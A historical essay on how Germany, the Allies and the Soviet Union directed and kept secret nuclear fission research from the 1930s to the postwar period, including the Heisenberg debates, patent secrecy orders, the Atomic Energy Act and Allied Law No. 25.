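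Walker grants in his 2024 book that Heisenberg did not fully understand bomb physics by the summer of 1942, but says that nobody in Britain or America did by then either. Reed disagrees, and he has the stronger case. He cites a memorandum that two émigrés, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote in Britain in March 1940, and British and American committee reports of 1941. Together these covered the critical mass, the yield, the trigger, the danger that the bomb would go off too early and the effects of radiation. In its survey of February 1942, the German army had not even recognised the need for fast neutrons.

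This does not make Rose right that a scientific error turned the authorities away from a bomb. The army's survey estimated that 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive would be enough, so nobody who relied on it rejected a bomb in the belief that it needed tonnes. The officials were unwilling to attempt separating even kilograms of uranium-235, and Heisenberg was right that this would take an enormous industrial effort.

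Ignorance may have mattered indirectly. No German official received a detailed case for taking a bomb seriously, comparable to the one Frisch and Peierls gave the British government, so officials had no such proposal to weigh against the judgement that a bomb would take too long. Reed thinks the argument over Heisenberg's understanding is largely pointless, because a bomb was beyond Germany's reach and building one involves far more than calculating a critical mass.

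### Did Heisenberg hold the work back?

The American writer Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg deliberately denied Hitler the bomb. His best documentary evidence is a letter Rudolf Ladenburg wrote in April 1941, which passed on a traveller's report from Berlin. According to the report, Heisenberg was trying to delay the work as much as he could because he feared the consequences of success, but he had to follow orders, so the Americans should hurry.

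The message had passed through several people before Ladenburg wrote it down. The traveller had heard it from a colleague in a technical laboratory, who was speaking about Heisenberg. Paul Rosbaud, an editor of *Die Naturwissenschaften* with good connections among scientists, is the one other witness of some weight. He told the Alsos mission in 1945 that Heisenberg belonged to a group who had written to colleagues abroad at the start of the war, promising to do only basic research. One recipient was a professor in Delft, but Popp and de Klerk report that the letter is not among his surviving papers.

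Walker replies that Heisenberg never delayed his wartime work, which can be traced almost completely through the institute's files, returned from Russian archives in 2004. He also asks what success would have meant in April 1941, when most Germans thought the war in Europe was already won and the army had no need for such a weapon. But Walker also finds that Heisenberg became ambivalent. He stopped promoting nuclear explosives after 1942 and did not push for them as hard as he could have.

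Heisenberg and Weizsäcker's visit to Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941 is the most famous episode in this dispute. After the war the two men said they had wanted Bohr's help in preventing all nuclear weapons. Bohr and his colleagues remembered the visitors urging them to cooperate with the occupiers, and Heisenberg expressing pleasure at German victories in the east. Bohr agreed that Heisenberg had brought up nuclear weapons, but did not agree that he had proposed to stop Germany from making them. In a letter to his wife at the time, Heisenberg wrote that it had naturally fallen to him to defend "our system" in political conversations.

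Walker suspects that the truth is somewhere between these accounts. But Weizsäcker's actions just before the trip count against the postwar version. In the first days of September he sent the army information from a Swedish newspaper about an Allied bomb project, and told the Education Ministry that the Americans were ahead in nuclear physics. Someone who wanted to stop officials from considering a German bomb would have had good reason not to mention either.

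Heisenberg's claim at Farm Hall that he had not wanted Hitler to win is also hard to take at face value. According to a June 1945 letter by the astronomer Gerard Kuiper, Heisenberg told a colleague in occupied Holland in 1943 that only Germany or Russia could rule Europe, and that Germany might be the lesser evil. This too is a recollection. The two statements need not contradict each other if he hoped for a German victory without Hitler, but they give little support to the idea that he was a saboteur.

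### Did the army avoid success as well?

Popp and de Klerk argue that the army also held back deliberately. In their account, Heisenberg had convinced himself that a bomb programme would take too long and exhaust the country, while the Army Ordnance Office feared that an impressive result would lead politicians to order one anyway, at the expense of weapons the army needed more. Both therefore avoided successes that a layman would notice, above all a self-sustaining reaction. They suggest that this would also explain the takeover of 1939, because the army may have wanted to keep the decision about a bomb away from amateurs.

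Their evidence for the army's motive comes from the memoirs Leeb wrote in 1947. He complained that the party was interfering more and more in technical matters, that experts had fallen under suspicion and that dilettantes were in favour. For the scientists' motives, they rely largely on Heisenberg's later statements. He said in 1968 that he had been afraid someone would say "Now let's go for the atomic bomb". But he also said he did not want to idealise his conduct, since he and his colleagues had acted partly for their own safety.

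The rest of the argument is an inference from the project's oddities. Harteck did not get his uranium, the army rejected graphite, nobody pooled the heavy water and nobody worked seriously on element 94. Popp and de Klerk say that because every one of these delayed the project, they must have been part of a strategy rather than a coincidence. They admit that they cannot prove this, because no internal army documents on the subject have survived, but they consider it the only explanation without contradictions.

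A small project with low priority and rival leaders loses time at nearly every decision, so it would show the same pattern, mostly delays, without any strategy. The theory also doesn't easily explain why, in February 1942, the army's survey and Heisenberg's lecture both promoted the prospect of a nuclear explosive. Popp and de Klerk discount the survey's introduction, but that was the part a politician was most likely to read.

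The German reactor experiments had no control rods and almost no protection against radiation. Popp and de Klerk infer that the physicists never meant to reach a self-sustaining reaction, which might have killed the experimenters. Walker thinks they left out the precautions because Heisenberg was determined to succeed and believed that a reactor would regulate itself. Walker's reading is more convincing for the last experiment, because Wirtz's team moved the reactor across a collapsing country in the hope of being first.

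### The missing cyclotrons

Popp and de Klerk find Germany's lack of cyclotrons, which it needed to study element 94, the most suspicious oddity. In 1939 the world had 14 working cyclotrons: nine in the United States, two each in Britain and Japan, and one in Denmark. Another 27 were under construction. Apart from a very small accelerator in Bonn, Germany had only Bothe's unfinished machine in Heidelberg, which took him six years to get running. Plans for another in Leipzig filled a thick file between April 1937 and June 1944, but it was never built.

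The Germans also left Bohr's cyclotron in Copenhagen alone. According to Popp and de Klerk, Heisenberg blocked plans to move it to Berlin, and a commission he led recommended returning Bohr's institute to the Danes after German forces occupied it in December 1943. Popp and de Klerk infer an unspoken agreement not to learn anything about element 94 that might prompt politicians to act.

The shortage of cyclotrons is unlikely to have been a deliberate attempt to prevent an atomic bomb, because Germany was already far behind in 1939 and the Leipzig plan had begun more than a year and a half before anyone discovered fission. Popp and de Klerk themselves mention that German science had been short of money since the First World War, which had favoured theory over expensive experiments. Heisenberg may still have wanted to avoid the subject when he refused Speer's offer in 1942 and protected the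 Copenhagen machine, though loyalty to Bohr would be enough to explain the latter.

### Karlsch's claim of a test

If the historian Rainer Karlsch is right, some German scientists pushed ahead with nuclear weapons work rather than holding back. By his account, Diebner's group tested a device late in the war. It would have contained only a little enriched uranium and some lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen, and was not an atomic bomb like those dropped on Japan.

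Walker accepted that there was a test, but he is not an independent judge because he published an article with Karlsch in 2005. He also thought the secret explained why Gerlach, who had supported Diebner, wept after Hiroshima and behaved like a defeated general. There are simpler reasons in the recordings. Gerlach told Hahn he was depressed because the Americans had outdone the Germans, and Heisenberg thought Gerlach was the only one of the recorded scientists who had really wanted a German victory.

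Other writers remain unconvinced. Popp and de Klerk insist that nobody in Germany worked on a nuclear weapon, and Reed writes that German scientists came nowhere close to developing one. Even a confirmed test would not show that Germany had a way to build a usable bomb, because it had no plant to produce the explosive. But such a test would be hard to reconcile with the theory that the whole project, including the army's own physicists, was avoiding weapons.

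### The scientists who left

Economists have measured one part of Goudsmit's explanation, the damage done by dismissing scientists. The 1933 law removed people for their ancestry or politics, not for poor work, and it hit some university departments hard and others not at all. Fabian Waldinger used this as a natural experiment, comparing changes after the dismissals in departments that had lost scientists with changes in those that had lost nobody. The unaffected departments showed what would probably have happened in the others without the law.

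*Quality Matters* (2010) studied doctoral students in mathematics. Raising the quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical difference between departments, increased a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a leading journal by 13 percentage points and of later becoming a full professor by 10 points. Students who lost good teachers in 1933 were thus at a disadvantage throughout their careers.

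The dismissals did not have the same effect on established scientists. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics, Waldinger found no evidence that those who stayed published fewer or weaker papers after losing colleagues in their own department, even outstanding ones. This suggests that losing colleagues did not make Heisenberg and Hahn worse scientists.

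The dismissals still harmed university departments. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares them with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of a department's scientists reduced its output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 per cent of its buildings reduced it by about 0.05. The universities recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals was still measurable in 1980. The remaining scientists worked as well as before, but output fell because the universities did not find equally good replacements for those they had dismissed.

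American invention benefited from the chemists who left Germany. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), by Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger, compared American patents in the émigrés' fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. It found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. Because émigrés might have chosen fields that were already promising in America, the paper also used the earlier work of all the chemists Germany had dismissed to predict which fields would be affected, and again found a substantial increase. Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to those fields rather than from established inventors becoming more productive.

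These studies measure careers, publications and patents, so they cannot show whether the dismissed physicists would have built a bomb for Hitler. The uranium project of 1939 was small enough to staff without them. A crash programme would have needed many more people, including the young theorists whose training had suffered most. The émigrés also thought highly of the colleagues they had left behind, and this opinion shaped the Allied response. Walker's main argument, as Reed summarises it, is that the German project mattered less for what it achieved than for how others perceived it, because fear of a German bomb drove the Allies to build their own.

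## How did the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union control the same research?

The Allied governments also made fission research secret and put it under state direction, but later than Germany did. In the United States the first restrictions came from physicists. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Berlin in 1933, thought of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He applied for a patent in 1934 and wanted to give it to the British Admiralty on condition that the navy kept it secret. *Scientists with a secret*, a Physics Today article (Weart, 1976), reports that British colleagues suspected Szilard of wanting to make money and found the idea of secrecy in science entirely alien. Even scientists who felt responsible for the consequences of their discoveries believed that secrecy would slow and corrupt research by interfering with open criticism.

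### The voluntary pause

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 and wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris on 2 February, suggesting that they might have to withhold results on a chain reaction. By March, experiments at Columbia University had shown that each fission releases about two neutrons. Szilard and his fellow émigrés Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner wanted to continue the research but keep the results from Germany. The Columbia physicists sent their reports to the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, to establish that they had been first, and asked the editor to delay printing them.

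According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, Niels Bohr joined an effort to stop publication of the research, and leading American and British physicists agreed to it. Joliot-Curie refused, apparently because the *Physical Review* had printed a letter on the subject that its author had sent before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Publication continued for about another year, although a few authors held papers back.

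Joliot-Curie's refusal alone was enough to defeat the plan. His report on the extra neutrons prompted German scientists to write to the Education Ministry and the army that April. His silence might have delayed those letters, but probably not for long, since any well-equipped nuclear physics laboratory could make the same measurement. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, reports that it was common knowledge in 1939 that an immensely destructive bomb had come closer.

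The next attempt went through the journals and worked better. On 14 February 1940 the editor of the *Physical Review*, Tate (1940), confirmed to Szilard that he would hold the article "Divergent Chain Reaction in Systems Composed of Uranium and Carbon" until Szilard released it. A divergent reaction has a *k* above 1, and the carbon was graphite, the moderator that the German army rejected. An American argument for graphite might have made the Germans reconsider, although Heisenberg had already told them that graphite would work if it was pure enough.

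In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit, concerned mainly about fission, proposed a committee to control what all American scientific journals published. Editors sent doubtful papers to the committee, which advised them whether to print. Breit and Tate corresponded about the restrictions with Szilard, Enrico Fermi, the Berkeley chemist Glenn Seaborg and others, over whom the committee had no legal power. The American Institute of Physics lists the letters in its archive catalogue.

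Scientists could keep credit for their discoveries because a journal could record when it received a paper and print it later. APS News (2024) gives the example of element 94. Seaborg, Edwin McMillan and their colleagues submitted a paper in January 1941 on what they suspected was the new element, and a second in March confirmed it. The *Physical Review* published both after the war, and Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951. In March 1946 the physicist Edward Condon agreed with Tate that further delay in publishing such papers "would do actual harm in interfering with research".

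### The paper that reached Berlin

A few weeks after Breit's proposal, McMillan and Philip Abelson published an important paper anyway. They had used the cyclotron at Berkeley to bombard uranium with neutrons, and found that uranium-238 captures a neutron and becomes uranium-239, which is unstable. One of its neutrons turns into a proton and emits an electron, which raises the number of protons from 92 to 93. The same thing happens again within days and produces element 94. McMillan and Abelson could not detect any radiation from element 94, so they concluded that it decayed very slowly. According to Popp and de Klerk, the pair estimated its half-life at almost a million years, whereas the true figure is 24,000.

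The *Physical Review* published these results in June 1940. The paper did not discuss explosives, but a reader who knew Bohr and Wheeler's theory of fission could work out that element 94 might be one. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, had just reached the same conclusion. In late May he sent Szilard a letter he had written for the same journal, "Atomic energy from U238", and asked whether he should withhold it, though he thought it too speculative to do any harm. Turner withheld the letter, but the experimental evidence for his idea was still published.

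The journal reached Berlin in July or August, at most about ten weeks after publication, and German physicists learned from it that the explosive they could hope to get from a reactor was element 94. The leak did less damage than it might have, because they had no large cyclotron for studying the element.

German physicists could still get the journal during the war. In March 1941 Weizsäcker photographed papers from it in Copenhagen and arranged for further copies. Bohr's institute then had every issue up to 15 January, according to the report that Walker prints. But by then Tate was filing American papers on fission instead of publishing them. He had received Seaborg's first paper on element 94 that January, so it was not in any issue that Weizsäcker could copy.

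### What silence gave away

Anyone who followed the journals could see that research was being withheld. TIME reported during the war that American scientific publications had accepted voluntary censorship, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was too little new research that was not secret. It also reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, which let foreign readers know where secret work was being done.

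In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron, and announced it in the *Physical Review*. Early in 1942 Flerov, then an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to the university library there to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and nothing on fission from the leading Americans. He concluded that they must be working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

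Igor Golovin, a colleague of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific leader of the later Soviet project, recalled that the lack of an American reaction to Flerov's discovery was one of the things that convinced the Soviets. This recollection is second-hand, from *The Advisers* by the American physicist Herbert York, as quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books. Soviet agents had also been sending reports on the British bomb project since the autumn of 1941, and these probably influenced the government more than a lieutenant's deduction from the American silence.

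Flerov could make his deduction because papers on fission disappeared so abruptly. The journals were full of them in 1939 and had none two years later. Continuing to publish harmless papers would have hidden the project better, but someone would have had to judge which papers were harmless, and McMillan and Abelson's paper shows how easily that judgement could go wrong.

Weizsäcker had seen similar evidence a year before Flerov. He noted in his Copenhagen report that Bohr's colleagues knew Fermi had begun work on nuclear energy in America, and that they had received no clear news from there since. He did not suggest in the report that the Americans might have deliberately stopped publishing.

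### Britain and its refugees

British secrecy rules accidentally helped start the Allied bomb project. The physics department at Birmingham was working on radar, and the authorities kept refugees from Germany and Austria out of that work. Otto Frisch was formally an enemy alien, and Rudolf Peierls had only just become a British subject. Both were free to think about fission, which officials considered less urgent, and in March 1940 they wrote their memorandum on a uranium bomb.

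Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass at about 600 grams of uranium-235. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, so the German army's 1942 estimate was much closer. The British mistake made the bomb look easier to build, and the government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to examine the idea. At first the committee excluded Frisch and Peierls from discussions of their own proposal because they were foreign-born. Peierls protested, and the chairman, George Thomson, found them a place on a technical subcommittee.

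University groups did most of the research, with help from the chemical company ICI. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb would need about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The government then put the work under a secret directorate called Tube Alloys and chose an ICI executive, Wallace Akers, to run it. Britain never built a full-scale enrichment plant during the war, and many of the British scientists moved to the American project from late 1943.

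Britain interned Klaus Fuchs, a German communist, in 1940, then cleared him in 1941 to work with Peierls. The rules on aliens that kept Frisch and Peierls out of meetings about their own idea did not keep Fuchs out of the research, and he gave British and American secrets to the Soviet Union.

### Research by contract

The MAUD report helped persuade American officials to expand their own programme in the autumn of 1941. By then the government already had an organisation through which to do this. Before the war it had paid for very little research outside agriculture, and many academics feared that public money would restrict their freedom. According to *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023), this changed in June 1940, when the engineer Vannevar Bush and his allies persuaded President Roosevelt to create a committee for weapons research. A year later the committee became part of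 a larger body under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development.

Bush's office usually paid universities and firms by contract to do the research, whereas in the First World War the government had drawn scientists out of their laboratories. Each contract set the problem and the secrecy rules, but the university or firm still employed the scientists. For large problems such as radar, a university ran a new central laboratory that recruited from all over the country. The office signed more than 2,200 contracts between 1940 and 1945, worth over nine billion dollars at 2022 prices. Some of them funded early fission research at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley.

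The terms were generous enough to attract criticism. Senator Harley Kilgore objected that many contractors could keep the patents on what they invented with public money, and that the contracts went mostly to big business and a handful of universities. The German army, by contrast, had paid only for materials and equipment.

### The army takes command

The bomb also required factories, and for these Bush turned to the army. In the summer of 1942 its Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the project its name, and in September General Leslie Groves took command. By the spring of 1943 the army had also taken over the fission research contracts from Bush's office. This takeover was much like the German one of 1939, in that the army now directed research at civilian institutions it did not own, but the American army also built an industry to make the bomb.

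According to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, the Army Corps of Engineers acquired the land, arranged the industrial contracts, and supplied power and water for three new towns in under two years. The essay, which an army general co-wrote for the think tank, argues for a similar role for the army today. It gives little credit to the companies, which employed most of the workers and supplied much of the engineering.

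| Site | Work | Owner | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, Washington | Making element 94 in reactors | Government | Du Pont |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium with magnets | Government | Tennessee Eastman |
| K-25, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium gas through porous barriers | Government | Union Carbide |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the bombs | Government | University of California |
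| Metallurgical Laboratory, Chicago | Reactor research | Mostly the university | University of Chicago |

The US government paid for new plants, kept the title to them and hired a company to run each one. It did not nationalise Du Pont or any of the other operators. Du Pont, which had a reputation for profiting from the previous war, accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs. The workforce reached about 125,000 in 1944. Congress did not turn government ownership of the plants into a legal monopoly until 1946.

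Scientists could refuse some kinds of control. Groves and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, at first planned to make the scientists there army officers. Two physicists whom Oppenheimer badly wanted, Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, objected that a laboratory could not work properly if rank decided scientific questions, and warned that many of their colleagues would not come. Groves agreed to a civilian laboratory for the experimental stage. He kept the option of putting the staff in uniform later but never used it. The German army had conscripted the scientists it needed, but Groves could not do the same because many of the people he needed already had important war work elsewhere.

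### Need to know

Groves wanted every worker to know only what the job required, and he compartmentalised the work on a far larger scale than Germany did. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were producing. Major John Lansdale, who ran counterintelligence, worked with the FBI and had his staff watch the sites and vet the workers.

Los Alamos was the main exception. Oppenheimer insisted that its scientists discuss the whole problem and held a weekly meeting where they could hear about work outside their own groups. Groves disliked this but accepted it.

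Compartmentalisation nearly caused an accident at Oak Ridge. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that the plant's staff knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb would need, but not how neutrons behave in water, and were storing the uranium in solution. Water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount of uranium can start a chain reaction in solution than when dry. Emilio Segrè, visiting from Los Alamos, noticed the danger, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the physics. The officer in charge had to decide on the spot whether to let his engineers hear the explanation, and he agreed.

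The looser rules at Los Alamos also made spying easier. Fuchs attended meetings there, and he and a young American physicist, Theodore Hall, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Groves could have limited what they knew, but only by making it harder for everyone else to solve the design problem.

The government had limited power outside the project. From 1943, the Office of Censorship asked the press not to print details about "atom smashing" or atomic energy, but an article in Physics Today explains that newspapers complied voluntarily. Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data* (2021), starts with the physicists around Szilard and then follows the later official system. Physicists had already been withholding fission papers for two years when Groves arrived.

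### Secrecy orders on patents

A law of 1 July 1940 allowed the US Patent Office to compel even inventors outside the war effort to keep their inventions secret, and to withhold their patents, if disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) examines the more than 11,000 orders that the office issued under this law.

American patent examiners sent any application that seemed to concern national defence to staff from four war agencies for review. Any one agency could impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift it. When secrecy was imposed, the inventor received a standard letter that forbade disclosure, suggested offering the invention to the government and provided no means of appeal. From 1941 an inventor who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a fine of 10,000 dollars. One order prohibited National Cash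 Register, a maker of office machines, from pursuing a patent application in Britain, so the company faced losing its rights there.

The office made about one application in 25 secret. Among applications that eventually became patents, the share was 38 per cent in radar and 75 per cent in nuclear reactions. On 30 November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all the secrecy orders at once. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy.

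Gross studied firms that had pre-1940 patents and at least one secrecy order, and tested whether those with a larger share of their wartime applications made secret were less likely to patent in the same field after the war. After allowing for pre-war records, a firm with all its applications in a field under secrecy was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none. The effect was still 25 points in the late 1950s. For firms and inventors with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, it was 67 points in 1946–50. Contractors of Bush's office showed no clear effect.

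Some of these firms may have kept inventing but held the results as trade secrets. Gross doubts that this explains much of the effect, because large firms would then have reacted more than small ones.

Gross tested whether secrecy held back later inventions by comparing patents kept secret for different lengths of time. The orders ended together, so an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Among patents from outside Bush's contractors, and relative to other patents in the same field and year, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely than those filed in 1940 to receive any later citation. The difference came mostly from inventions filed three or four years afterwards and then faded. Other inventors eventually found the secret inventions, but Gross describes a "lost generation" of follow-on work that would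 have built on them in the meantime.

Secrecy also appears to have delayed sales. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the firm with the most secrecy orders, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

The orders kept inventions out of public view. Gross took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war and counted how often they appeared in other patents and in Google Books. The use of stems from secret patents jumped only in 1945. This is good evidence that the public did not learn about the inventions, but it is not evidence about whether foreign governments did, because spies would not have published what they found. Gross also left out the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which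 stayed secret after 1945, so his figures cover only secrecy that ended with the war.

### What the contracts left behind

Bush's contracts, by contrast, increased later invention. Gross and Sampat followed patents from 1930 to 1970 in groups defined by county and technology, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, and compared the groups by the share of their 1940s patents that came from the office's contracts. Before the war, patenting had followed similar trends across the groups. By 1970, the groups with the highest shares were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than those with none.

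In Middlesex County, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the main radar laboratory, electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell briefly and were at ten times their pre-war level in 1960. New firms and firms from elsewhere moved in, and the growth did not come mainly from the wartime contractors or from inventions that built directly on theirs. American patenting in these technologies also grew faster than patenting abroad after the war, which suggests that the county's growth was not just invention shifting from other counties.

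The study measures the combined effect of money, new laboratories and military direction, so it does not show that direction alone helped research. But it does show that several years of state-directed and largely secret work need not damage a field for long. Gross's findings suggest that this depends on what researchers get in return for secrecy. Contractors had a government customer and could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, and their later patenting did not clearly suffer. The firms that suffered had been ordered to keep their inventions secret and usually got nothing in return.

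### The Soviet Union

The Soviet state already owned the country's mines, factories and research institutes, so scientists had no private employer to protect them. Kurchatov had run a small fission laboratory since 1943, but the atomic project became a national priority only after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945 Stalin created a Special Committee to direct it, led by Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. The committee's executive agency controlled mines, factories and institutes, and used large numbers of prisoners to build the new plants.

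The secret police also ran prison laboratories, where convicted scientists and engineers worked in their own fields under guard. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev both worked in such laboratories during the war. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky, also a prisoner, studied the effects of radiation for the atomic project at a closed laboratory in the Urals.

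German specialists also lived under guard, but with better pay and housing. Gustav Hertz and Manfred von Ardenne worked on enrichment near the Black Sea. Nikolaus Riehl, who had offered the Auer Company's help to the German army in 1939, produced uranium metal for the first Soviet reactors, and Stalin made him a Hero of Socialist Labour.

Pyotr Kapitsa, the best-known physicist on the Special Committee, complained to Stalin in the autumn of 1945 that Beria treated scientists as subordinates. He compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. Stalin let Kapitsa leave the committee and the following year dismissed him from his own institute, but did not have him arrested.

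The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the committee began work. Beria had insisted on copying the American plutonium bomb from the spies' reports, and Kurchatov used those reports to check his colleagues' results without telling most of them the source. The designers were copying a bomb that had already worked, so their speed is weak evidence of how well original research would have gone under police control.

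## What happened when governments monopolised or banned whole fields after 1945?

After 1945, governments were most successful at stopping work that needed scarce materials or large machines. The United States kept private companies out of nuclear power for eight years, and the occupying powers kept reactors out of Germany for longer. American officials later tried and failed to restrict cryptography, which needs only mathematics and a computer. The Soviet government did crush genetics, which also needs little equipment, because it controlled every job a geneticist could hold, but geneticists in other countries continued their work.

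### The American monopoly

During the war, the American government owned most of the bomb plants but did not forbid others to build them. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* turned this ownership into a legal monopoly and gave it to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces kept a liaison committee that could take disagreements as far as the President. Companies could keep running the plants under contract.

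Section 5 made the Commission the owner of all "fissionable material" in the country, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the Commission added to the list. Previous owners received compensation. Under section 4, nobody else could own a plant that could produce enough of this material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private owners could keep uranium ore, but they needed a licence to sell it once it was mined.

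Together these rules made private nuclear power stations impossible, although the Act did not explicitly ban them. A natural-uranium reactor makes plutonium, so only the Commission could own any reactor big enough to be useful. Section 7 provided for commercial licences, but outside research the Commission could not license an activity that produced fissionable material. Before licensing other uses, it had to report to Congress and wait 90 days.

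The Act nationalised the field but left research legal. Scientists needed no licence to study reactors, and section 6 let them research weapons as long as they did not make any. Congress directed the Commission to distribute enough material for "widespread independent research", but never enough for a bomb. Universities could own small reactors, and in 1953 North Carolina State College became the first to start one.

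The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted what researchers could tell one another. Its category of "restricted data" covered everything about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission released. These data were secret as soon as anyone produced them, even in a private laboratory, whereas information ordinarily becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Lawyers later described restricted data as "born secret".

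Anyone who passed on restricted data intending to injure the United States faced a maximum penalty of death. Someone who only had reason to believe that the data would be used to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation risked ten years in prison. Prosecutors had to prove either that intent or that reason to believe, and they needed the Attorney General's express direction to begin, so a careless conversation between colleagues was not automatically a crime.

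Section 11 revoked patents that were useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, and gave inventors 60 days to report any new invention of this kind. Unlike most firms that had received secrecy orders during the war, the holders of revoked patents had a right to compensation.

The monopoly covered only American territory. The Act banned exchanging information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, this caused a serious rift with Britain, which had contributed people and technology to the wartime project. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union acquired one.

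In 1954 Congress replaced the Act. Private companies could now build and own reactors under licence, patent civilian uses and apply for access to some restricted data. They still had to lease nuclear fuel from the government, which did not allow private ownership until 1964. The new law also permitted agreements to share civilian technology with other countries.

It is hard to tell how much the eight-year monopoly delayed nuclear power. A government reactor in Idaho generated electricity in December 1951, probably earlier than any private company would have. The Soviet and British stations that supplied a public grid before any large American one were also state-owned. The monopoly most clearly hurt firms that wanted to enter the business and could not.

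### The hydrogen bomb article

The 1954 Act kept the rule that atomic information was secret from the moment it was created. It had separate sections on communicating, receiving, tampering with and disclosing restricted data, and another on injunctions, which are court orders forbidding an action in advance. The government used these powers against a magazine in 1979.

*The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works by Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training. Morland wanted to show that secrecy was preventing public debate about nuclear weapons. He had worked out the design from published literature, interviews and visits to weapons plants, without access to classified documents. The government argued that his article was still restricted data, because the law treated secrets that a citizen had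 reconstructed the same as leaked ones.

On 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication. He accepted that a mistaken ruling for the government would infringe press freedom, but wrote that a mistake the other way "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He feared that the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement.

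The injunction lasted less than six months. A researcher working for the defence found reports on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, then set out much of the same material in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

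Nobody went to prison. The case ended before the appeal court ruled, so judges have never settled whether the Constitution lets the government classify an idea that a private person has worked out independently. The lawsuit also did some of the damage it was meant to prevent, because the government confirmed by suing that Morland was broadly right, which a foreign weapons designer could not have learned from the article alone.

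Still, no private person has built a hydrogen bomb. A reader of the article would have needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, a working fission bomb and an industry to make the other parts. Governments kept their monopoly on the materials after they lost control of the information.

### Law No. 25 in occupied Germany

In Germany, Allied troops controlled every laboratory that the country's few uranium scientists might return to. On 29 April 1946 the four occupation powers issued Law No. 25, the Allied Control Council's *Control of Scientific Research* (1946). Article II banned applied research on anything "of a wholly or primarily military nature" and on every subject in Schedule A, which began with applied nuclear physics, followed by aerodynamics, rockets and jet engines, marine propulsion and shipbuilding. Researchers could work on the subjects in Schedule B with written permission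 from the commander of their occupation zone.

The Allied Control Council treated fundamental research more leniently, defining it as exploratory work to discover new knowledge, laws of nature, compounds or materials. A German physicist could do such research even on a Schedule A subject if his institute first sent the zone commander a written description. But Article III of the law banned any fundamental research that needed installations whose size or special construction would make them valuable for military work. Heisenberg could therefore calculate how neutrons behave in uranium, but he could not build a reactor to test his calculations.

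The Allied Control Council also required every institute to register its staff and to send in technical reports every four months, detailed enough for an expert to check the results. An annual report had to explain the year's work in language as untechnical as possible, presumably for the officers who would read it. Military courts could sentence offenders to up to five years in prison, up to fifteen years' hard labour or, in serious cases, death. The rules applied to universities and companies as well as research institutes. *Applied Science Restricted In Germany* (1946), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described them to American readers as rigid.

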